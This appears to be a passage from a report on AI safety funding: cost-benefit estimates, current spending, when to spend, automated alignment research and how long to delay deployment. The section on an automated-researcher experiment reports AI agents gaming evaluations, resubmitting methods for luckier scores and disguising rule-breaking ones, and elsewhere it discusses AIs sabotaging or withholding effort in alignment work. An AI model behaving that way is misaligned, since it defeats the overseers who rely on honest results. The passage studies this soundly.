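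They then consider a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7 percent a year for ten years, as though all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those people are counted.

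These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1. International cooperation could justify still more spending. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cautious test for the United States alone, but could pass it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

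The two papers make very different assumptions about how much risk each dollar removes. In Jones's baseline, the first $28 trillion, about a year of American economic output, lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Per dollar, the reduction is 28 times as large under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption and 140 times as large under their preferred one. Part of the gap arises because they include pandemics and nuclear war, which leaves more risk to remove. For a 1 percent risk, with the full cost counted, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero at his own assumed return, but it would be about 1.4 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $400 billion, if spending on AI safety earned even Shulman and Thornley's cautious return.

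Shulman and Thornley's calculation is also less relevant to alignment research than its total suggests, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of their package and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. But the AI portion needs only a small expected reduction in risk to be worth funding. On their cautious inputs, cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. A $10 billion programme therefore pays for itself if it has a 1 in 650 chance of achieving that cut, or if it is certain to cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points.

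### What funders spend now

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

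Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a platform for funding charitable projects. Its figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another. A commitment can also cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research laboratory, covers the next two years. The totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most government spending, so the world spends more than $1.85 billion on AI safety in the broad sense. The excess is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish comparable accounts.

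One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion, or 150 times the expected philanthropic total for 2026. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate AI investment worldwide at about $252 billion in 2024, roughly 1,500 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

The field also employs few people. In 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations known for AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These rough estimates miss many academics, some Chinese groups and people who do safety work without calling it that. They also include some staff whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk.

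Counts of research papers include the work of many of the academics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the project could check had one.

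Older and broader counts give lower shares. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a finding by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) that about 2 percent of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt directly with safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which added data for 2023, found an especially large jump that year, though from a very low base. The Georgetown figures cover scholarly publications of every kind, so they can't be combined with the conference figures into a single trend. The share of papers also doesn't measure the share of spending. Safety papers might cost much less to produce than the training runs behind the most capable models, and the most expensive capabilities work often doesn't appear at conferences.

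### What the next dollar buys

Shulman and Thornley, like Bostrom, expect the best opportunities to be used first. They think returns to spending to prevent catastrophes diminish steeply, partly because each successful measure leaves less risk for the others to reduce. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research that halves the first chance would, on its own, lower the combined risk by half a percentage point, and so would an early-warning system that halves the second. If both are adopted, the second measure lowers the risk by only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved it. The same should hold for AI wherever one safeguard catches failures that another would have caught.

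Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and they saw plenty of cheap opportunities left. Funders now expect to give nearly twenty times as much, so Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the return on the next dollar may be out of date. But more capable models have also made possible some projects that were impossible five years ago.

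Jones's paper gives two very different estimates of the return on safety spending. Besides the baseline function, he offers a rule of thumb he considers plausible: raising spending by 1 percent throughout the period lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level. If philanthropic funding stayed at $1.85 billion a year for a decade and the initial risk were 1 percent, an extra dollar would be worth about $18 in American lives under that rule, but only about 40 cents under the baseline function. The rule of thumb therefore supports a large increase from today's small budgets, while the baseline function supports no increase at that level of risk.

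Choosing between them would be easier if funders could measure the return, but nobody can observe how much a grant has lowered the probability of an event that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1-point reduction by imagining a large set of worlds that match what people know about ours, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This is a reasonable way to make the claim concrete, but the estimate rests on their judgement rather than a track record.

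Funders can count papers, tools and new researchers, and those counts have risen quickly, but they don't show whether catastrophe has become less likely as a result. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* doesn't score papers for relevance to existential risk, because its authors found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgments were sometimes contradictory. The mix of topics gives some reason to doubt that the risk has fallen. Across all the years it covered, the project found 657 papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but only nine on control, which tries to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. Conference papers are a poor guide to this mix, though, because many safety researchers publish on websites and in workshops instead. Even a good result reduces the risk only if the method works on the systems that matter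 and their developers use it.

Uncertainty about the return isn't by itself a reason to spend less. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected reduction is 0.01 points, more than six times the reduction needed to break even on Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs. A funder can also start small and expand the programmes that seem to work. The lack of measurements is a stronger objection to Jones's largest figures, because at 15.8 percent of GDP, overestimating effectiveness would waste trillions of dollars.

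Funding may also grow faster than the number of people available to use it. Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and names its own staff's time as the main limit on its impact. Experienced researchers can supervise only a limited number of newcomers well, which leads organisations to hire people who need little training and turn others away. The number of technical staff at safety organisations grew by about 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2025, while the funding in Manifund's list is due to triple in a single year. If the supply of researchers can't grow that fast, part of the new money will go into higher salaries for the same people.

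PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled such a bottleneck. In the main scenario, the money available each year jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders turn shares into cash. Organisations can use only $0.92 billion of it well that year, and they don't catch up until 2033. These figures depend on assumptions about share prices, donors and hiring, and the starting point already looks too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, though some of that will pay for work in later years. The model is more useful as a warning that a sudden rise in funding can leave billions of dollars idle than as an estimate of the amount.

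Higher pay is not necessarily wasted. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer better salaries to compete for talented people, and a salary that draws an engineer away from capabilities work adds to safety work while slowing capabilities. It also encourages them to buy more computing power, which lets the same researchers run larger experiments. In the conference data, most people who write safety papers have no visible connection to the dedicated organisations, which suggests that the potential workforce is much larger than 1,100. Some of them might do more safety work, or more relevant work, if someone paid for it.

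AI systems might relieve the shortage too. Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, has a grant of $160 million to pursue alignment research with heavy use of AI. Resolution argues in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that frontier systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems. If so, a funder could get more research by paying for computing power, with far fewer new staff. Resolution has an obvious interest in this view and still has to demonstrate success, which it says it will do before seeking larger sums from other donors. The approach also moves part of the bottleneck to checking the work. If experienced researchers have to read everything the systems produce, their time will still limit how much useful research the money can buy.

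### Proposed shares of budgets and computing

Some proposals set a fixed share of spending, which avoids having to estimate returns. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research would have to put at least $1 billion towards those aims. If the whole industry followed such a rule, it would probably raise far more than philanthropists can, and the sum would grow with spending on capabilities.

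The one-third target reflects priorities and is not the solution to an equation like Jones's. It doesn't account for whether the next dollar would do more good in alignment research, in security or somewhere else, and it is the same for a company whose models are harmless as for one whose models are dangerous. A company that is short of the target also has a reason to relabel work that improves both safety and capabilities, for example by counting all its training in following instructions as safety. Because AI companies impose risks on everyone else, Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

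OpenAI made the best-known voluntary promise of this kind. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because the amount was based on the 2023 supply, it would equal only 2 percent of OpenAI's total by the end of that period if the total grew tenfold. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent.

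## Whether to do the research early or late

A funder who has decided how much to spend on alignment research still has to decide when to spend it. Nobody knows when AGI will be launched, and we assume here that nothing the funder does will change the date. A researcher hired today might train ten others by then, or might spend five years on a kind of AI system that developers later abandon. Money saved for later earns interest, but it buys no research if AGI is launched before anyone spends it.

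### Different work for different years

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His main reason for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or may do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway or that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

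Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Work that attracts more people or money can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of labour later. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose its original values.

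He thought using labour for growth or for finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If both of his estimates compare an early hour with the same hour of later research, the best use of an hour in 2014 was a hundred times as valuable as the worst. He still saw a place for some specific research early on, because it can show whether a risk is credible, earn academic respect and help with fundraising. In each case, though, the research is valuable mainly because it helps steer the field or make it grow.

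Surveys at the time gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so Ord recommended a decade of setting direction and growing the field, with more specialised research in the decades after. That decade is over, and forecast timelines have become much shorter. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. On his original reasoning, the balance should now have shifted a long way towards direct research.

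However, Ord's forecast is very uncertain, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years, so slow projects keep much of their value. He puts the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new organisation that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If it would do three times as much good as the best quick project, it is still worth 2.4 times as much. But safety work is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work today more valuable. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

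Some projects can help whether AGI arrives early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. The reverse is less reliable, because some work that would help with a late arrival loses value if nobody starts it now.

### A model of the spending schedule

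Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned this trade-off into a model. A single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides part of it between research and influence over the companies building AI, and invests the rest. Research and influence are both stocks, which build up as the funder spends and wear away over time. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses, the stock of research R changes each year by

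x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is that year's spending on research. The exponent of 0.3 means that returns diminish steeply: spending ten times as much in a year buys only about twice as much research. Ignoring interest and decay, a funder who spreads a sum evenly over ten years gets five times as much research as one who spends it all in a single year. This is a strong reason to start early. The second term assumes that 3 percent of existing research becomes obsolete each year.

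Influence decays much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and competition makes it more expensive. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 percent as much. The reason to wait is that unspent money grows. They assumed it would earn 20 percent a year at first, and eventually 8.5 percent.

The two stocks together determine how well prepared the world is. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work adds a great deal in the middle of the curve and little at either end. Because AGI's arrival date is uncertain, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year, discounts the result by 2 percent a year, and adds up all the years. The best schedule has the highest total.

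The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels differ mainly in the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the last row in different places.

| Difficulty (chance of success in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
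| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent. Spending should be fastest if the problem is hard and AGI is near, and slowest if the problem is hard and AGI is far off. With decades available, a funder at the flat bottom of the S-curve does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

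A better spending schedule brings a moderate gain. In most cases the best schedule raises the discounted probability of success by 5 to 15 percent compared with spending only the interest. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the gain ranges from 1.6 percent in the hard, 2050 case to 39 percent in the medium, 2030 case. Cook and Corlouer estimate a gain of 15 to 50 percent over funders' projected behaviour, though another version of their paper gives 5 to 35 percent. These gains are relative, so a 15 percent gain might raise the probability from 28 to 32 percent. The size of the budget often matters more than the schedule. Halving the budget lowers the discounted probability of success from 32 to 22 percent.

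Most of the roughly 40 inputs are guesses. When Cook varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, close to the bottom of the original range. In a simpler model, where the funder also values money left over after AGI arrives, the best rate is never more than 5 percent a year, even if the median arrival date is only a decade away. The case for spending more than 3 percent a year is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 35 percent.

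### Warning signs and the most likely year

Funders might learn that AGI is coming soon while they can still spend some of their remaining money on last-minute work. Cook and Corlouer call this late warning a fire alarm. A six-month warning in which funders can use 10 percent of the money raises the discounted probability of success by 36 percent, and a one-year warning in which they can use 20 percent raises it by 56 percent. In the model, the prospect of a warning also increases spending beforehand, although one might expect it to favour saving. Cook and Corlouer suspect this is because the extra help brings the steep part of the S-curve within reach, as a larger budget would.

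They also built a second model, in which the funder has a growing stock of assets such as skills, trust and contacts, and can use them up on direct work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. In every case they tried, the funder draws on the stock most heavily after the most likely year for AGI to arrive, because the stock grows by 20 percent a year or more while the chance of arrival falls only slowly after its peak. For example, if that chance is 6 percent in the most likely year and 5.5 percent in the next, a unit of effort saved for a year becomes 1.2 units and is worth 10 percent more, or about 8 percent more after discounting.

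The result makes more sense given that forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail, with the most likely year well before the midpoint. The forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, peaks in 2028, but Ord notes that it gives only a 27 percent chance of top-expert-level AI by then. A funder who saves past the peak will therefore probably still have time to spend the money before AGI arrives. A more serious problem is that Cook and Corlouer gave very little weight to the first few years in their forecasts, and they accept that more weight there would raise early spending. The world would also be least prepared in those years, which is why Ord wants governments and academics to give an early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify.

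Better forecasts would help some funders more than others. An extension of the model compares two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who switches from certainty in one to certainty in the other and adjusts the spending schedule expects to gain 20 or 35 percent, depending on the direction. A funder whose confidence in either forecast rises from 40 to 60 percent gains very little, because the best schedule hardly changes.

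### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer assumed that their funder started with $4 billion, based on fortunes of about $32 billion committed to effective altruism. More than half of that $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a month after they published. Other donors have since more than filled the gap. Philanthropists expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, nearly half of the funder's starting budget. The old estimate of 3 percent a year is therefore out of date, but nobody can calculate the new rate without knowing how much the new donors intend to give in total.

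The arrival dates in the table are also out of date. In 2022, a median of 2030 was eight years away and a median of 2040 was eighteen. Ord's median of 2038 is now twelve years away, between those two cases, and Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is closer than any case in the table. The model recommends a higher spending rate when the funder is richer and when the arrival date is earlier, so both changes favour faster spending.

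The model ignores research that happens without the funder's money, and Cook and Corlouer expected this omission to be its biggest weakness. In the conference data, most of the recent growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. If those researchers would solve the same problems anyway, the funder's schedule matters less.

The model also assumes that doubling last-minute spending produces only 3.5 percent more research, partly because Cook and Corlouer expected that a few highly skilled people would have to do the final work one step at a time. Whether that is still a good guess depends on how much alignment research has to happen in sequence and how much of it AI systems can do.

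### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some alignment researchers think that calendar time is scarcer than labour. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these are five-year projects that different people can do at the same time. The other hundred are four lines of work that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the long lines of work and 36 on the shorter projects, and four thousand researchers would need just as long. If the research starts only 24 years before AGI arrives, spending more money at the end won't get it finished in time.

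Suppose researchers must define what it means for a model to have a goal, find a way to measure goals inside a model, design training that changes them, and test the method on a much larger model. Each step takes two years and needs the result of the previous one, so a team that starts in 2026 finishes in 2034. A funder who waits until 2030 and spends ten times as much might cut each step to 18 months, but would still finish in 2036. If AGI arrives in 2035, only the smaller, earlier programme finishes in time.

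Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence. Observing how existing models behave is easy to divide among many people, but theoretical work is harder to divide. Those who think alignment requires long chains of sequential work point to general relativity and the rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which took someone years of concentrated thought. They add that misleading concepts in mathematics and physics have often persisted until a new generation replaced them. They also observe that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research programmes, so quadrupling the number of researchers doesn't make any one programme four times faster.

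These examples show that some problems need a long sequence of ideas, but not that alignment is one of them. Examples from engineering might suggest much shorter sequences. Of his considerations, Ord was least sure about serial depth, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. He also noted that a long sequence is no use if it starts from the wrong problem. In Cook and Corlouer's model, highly sequential research justified a higher rate of spending, but so did research that was very easy to divide. They could not explain the first result.

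### Leaving the work to later systems

People who favour later research reply that much of today's work concerns systems that will soon be obsolete. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, researchers could test their ideas on it directly, more scientists would take the problem seriously and funding would be easier to find. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress at that stage. But very little time may be left by then, because several companies could reach the same point together or thieves could steal the model. Adding researchers can't fully make up for lost time when each step depends on the one before. Ten thousand researchers working for one year provide as many person-years as a thousand working for ten, but they can't finish a sequence of steps that takes five years.

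AI labour might overcome this problem by shortening each step as well as adding more workers. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for aiming for an "alignment MVP", an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such a system should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence alone, they could build the MVP first and use it to go faster. The MVP might also succeed where humans alone would fail.

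For the plan to work, people must be able to tell good alignment research from bad. They must also avoid or contain AIs that sabotage the research or hold back their best work. And developers must provide enough time, data, staff and computing power. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly fail to meet any of these conditions.

Alignment research is easiest to judge when the result is a number that goes up or down. It is harder to judge in ordinary science, where researchers can run experiments and check predictions or proofs. It is hardest in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where people have little to rely on except thinking about the question, as in much of philosophy and futurism. He expects AI to automate experimental alignment research first and then help develop better ways to check conceptual research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less confident. In *Automated alignment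 is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that even AIs that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, because so many of the tasks are hard to supervise.

If Carlsmith is right, some research becomes more urgent because AI will do much of the rest. A method for checking research done by AIs is useful only if it exists before people rely on that research, and its value grows with the amount of research the AIs then do. Developing such a method is closer to what Ord describes as investment in growth than to his category of research on specific problems. A fix for a flaw in one current model can more safely wait.

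### A test of automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI can already do. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 act as the researcher and try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

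Four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents then worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

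On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on a single test.

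The best methods closed from 26 percent (for sycophancy) to 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and the improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

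Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at the reported $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human proposals they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the average human proposal 20 percent, but Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

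In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI can help align the next. It is weak evidence that the usual training is unnecessary, because the agents were improving their score on the same kind of simulated conversations used to measure the result, and those covered only ten faults.

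The experiment also shows how much AI labour depends on earlier human work. People had already created the benchmarks, and for sycophancy 98 percent of the agents' methods followed a technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the sycophancy score fell from 29 to 21 percent, though they ran each version only once. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. Early research may therefore help most by giving agents more literature to read and more benchmarks to test against, even if researchers can do little to improve the agents' choice of method.

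The monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise methods that broke the rules. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined system might manipulate the tests. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

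### Whether capabilities will speed up more

AI that speeds up alignment research can also speed up capabilities research, and may speed it up more. Lermen expects this in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*. Carlsmith fears a future in which AI makes rapid progress in improving AI while safety still depends on a few slow humans. Much capabilities research is easy to check because it aims to raise a number. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can judge capabilities by revenue, and can recover from failed attempts and try again. Alignment depends more on human judgement, and its worst failures may be permanent.

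Capabilities research also has bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how limits on how much work can happen at once could slow or prevent an explosion in technology, although AI researchers might partly compensate by getting better at choosing what to try. Carlsmith takes some comfort that companies need reliable ways to check AI work in every field, so they will invest in a problem that alignment shares. The solutions could still come too late if AI automates capabilities research long before most other science.

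METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that capabilities research is already speeding up. Chen and colleagues measured success at fixing particular faults, so we can't tell from their results how much faster alignment research as a whole is moving. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. The researchers expect that more dangerous kinds of faults will appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test take far longer. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

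Even a modest difference in how much AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace developers are six years from AGI and alignment research needs five more years to be ready for it. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, AGI arrives in two years and alignment research is ready in two and a half. Alignment research would have to become more than 2.5 times as fast to finish first. If earlier spending had already completed a year and a half of the alignment work, doubling its speed would be enough, with three months to spare. If instead two of the five years consist of steps that AI can't shorten, no amount of AI labour will finish the work in time, and the only remedy left is to delay the launch.

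## How long to wait before deploying a system that is ready

A developer with a system ready to launch can lower the probability of catastrophe by waiting, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime, and a war or a pandemic could prevent the launch. In 2021, Binder worked out the simplest rule for balancing these risks, in a model that Bostrom describes as minimalist. Bostrom's paper on timing adds longer lives, discounting, risk aversion and safety tests to the same trade-off.

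### When waiting stops paying

Let h be the background hazard, p₀ the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today, and g the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of a good outcome is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Write p for the catastrophe probability at time t. Waiting slightly longer raises the second factor at a proportional rate of gp/(1 − p) and lowers the first at a rate of h. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal:

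gp / (1 − p) = h

The risk at launch is then h/(g + h), and the wait needed to reach it is

t = (1/g) × ln[p₀(g + h)/h]

If the risk is already below that level, the developer should launch at once. The table uses a starting risk of 30 percent and a background death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live.

| Rate of safety progress (g) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
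| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% a year | None | 30% | 70% |
| 10% a year | 4.1 years | 20% | 72% |
| 20% a year | 5.0 years | 11% | 79% |
| 50% a year | 3.7 years | 4.8% | 87% |
| 200% a year | 1.6 years | 1.2% | 95% |

These rates are continuous, so they can exceed 100 percent. A rate of 20 percent lowers the risk from 30 to 24.6 percent in the first year, and a rate of 200 percent lowers it to 4.1 percent.

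The wait is longest when progress is middling, because a higher g makes it worth waiting for a lower risk but also brings the risk down sooner. When g is 5 percent, waiting initially improves the chance of a successful launch by 2.1 percent a year, which is less than the 2.5 percent hazard, so it is better to deploy immediately. When g is 200 percent, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 1 percent, but that takes only 19 months. With these inputs, the longest wait is almost exactly five years, when g is 17.5 percent.

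The choice of h matters even more. If h covers only human extinction, at perhaps 0.1 percent a year, the best wait at a g of 20 percent rises from 5 years to 20, and the risk at launch falls to 0.5 percent. This is the impersonal case for delay with a background hazard included. Bostrom instead counts the deaths of individuals, which greatly increases the harm from waiting.

### Counting years of life

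The 97 percent threshold comes from Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching. In its general form, launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

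In his next model people can launch whenever they like, and the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. Life expectancy is highest if they wait for

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the continuous rate of safety progress, about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. If nobody died after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero and the formula would be the same as Binder's. Launching at once is best only if the current risk is below about 19 percent when risk falls by 10 percent a year, or below 3.4 percent when it halves every year. The 97 percent threshold therefore applies only to people who will never get a safer chance.

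The next table shows how the best wait changes as Bostrom adds assumptions, each row keeping those above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
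| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Most of the other waits Bostrom calculates are shorter than ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. For one such case, a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, his published table wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years. A commenter calculated 31.4 years, and Bostrom's formula gives the same result.

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the gain from a successful launch relative to what people risk. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people are risking, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent.

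A better life after launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, and the same discount rate, the best wait is 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. If life becomes infinitely better, it is still about 3.6 years. In that case, life before the launch hardly counts and all that matters is living to see a successful launch, which is Binder's problem again. Discounting then acts like an extra background hazard, so it shortens the wait instead of lengthening it.

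Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. To account for this risk aversion, he values each extra year of life less than the one before, using a fairly mild curvature of 0.26 from health economics research. Someone with this curvature would refuse the coin flip but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for a doubling of their remaining life. In the two cases where the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the launch still goes ahead at a risk of 18 to 21 percent.

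The best date also varies by person. In the model without discounting, with a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about four years. Someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would launch earlier. The best date would be later if years beyond about 70 added little value to a life. Bostrom rejects that premise because it judges those years by the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now, which superintelligence might remove.

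### Before and after the system exists

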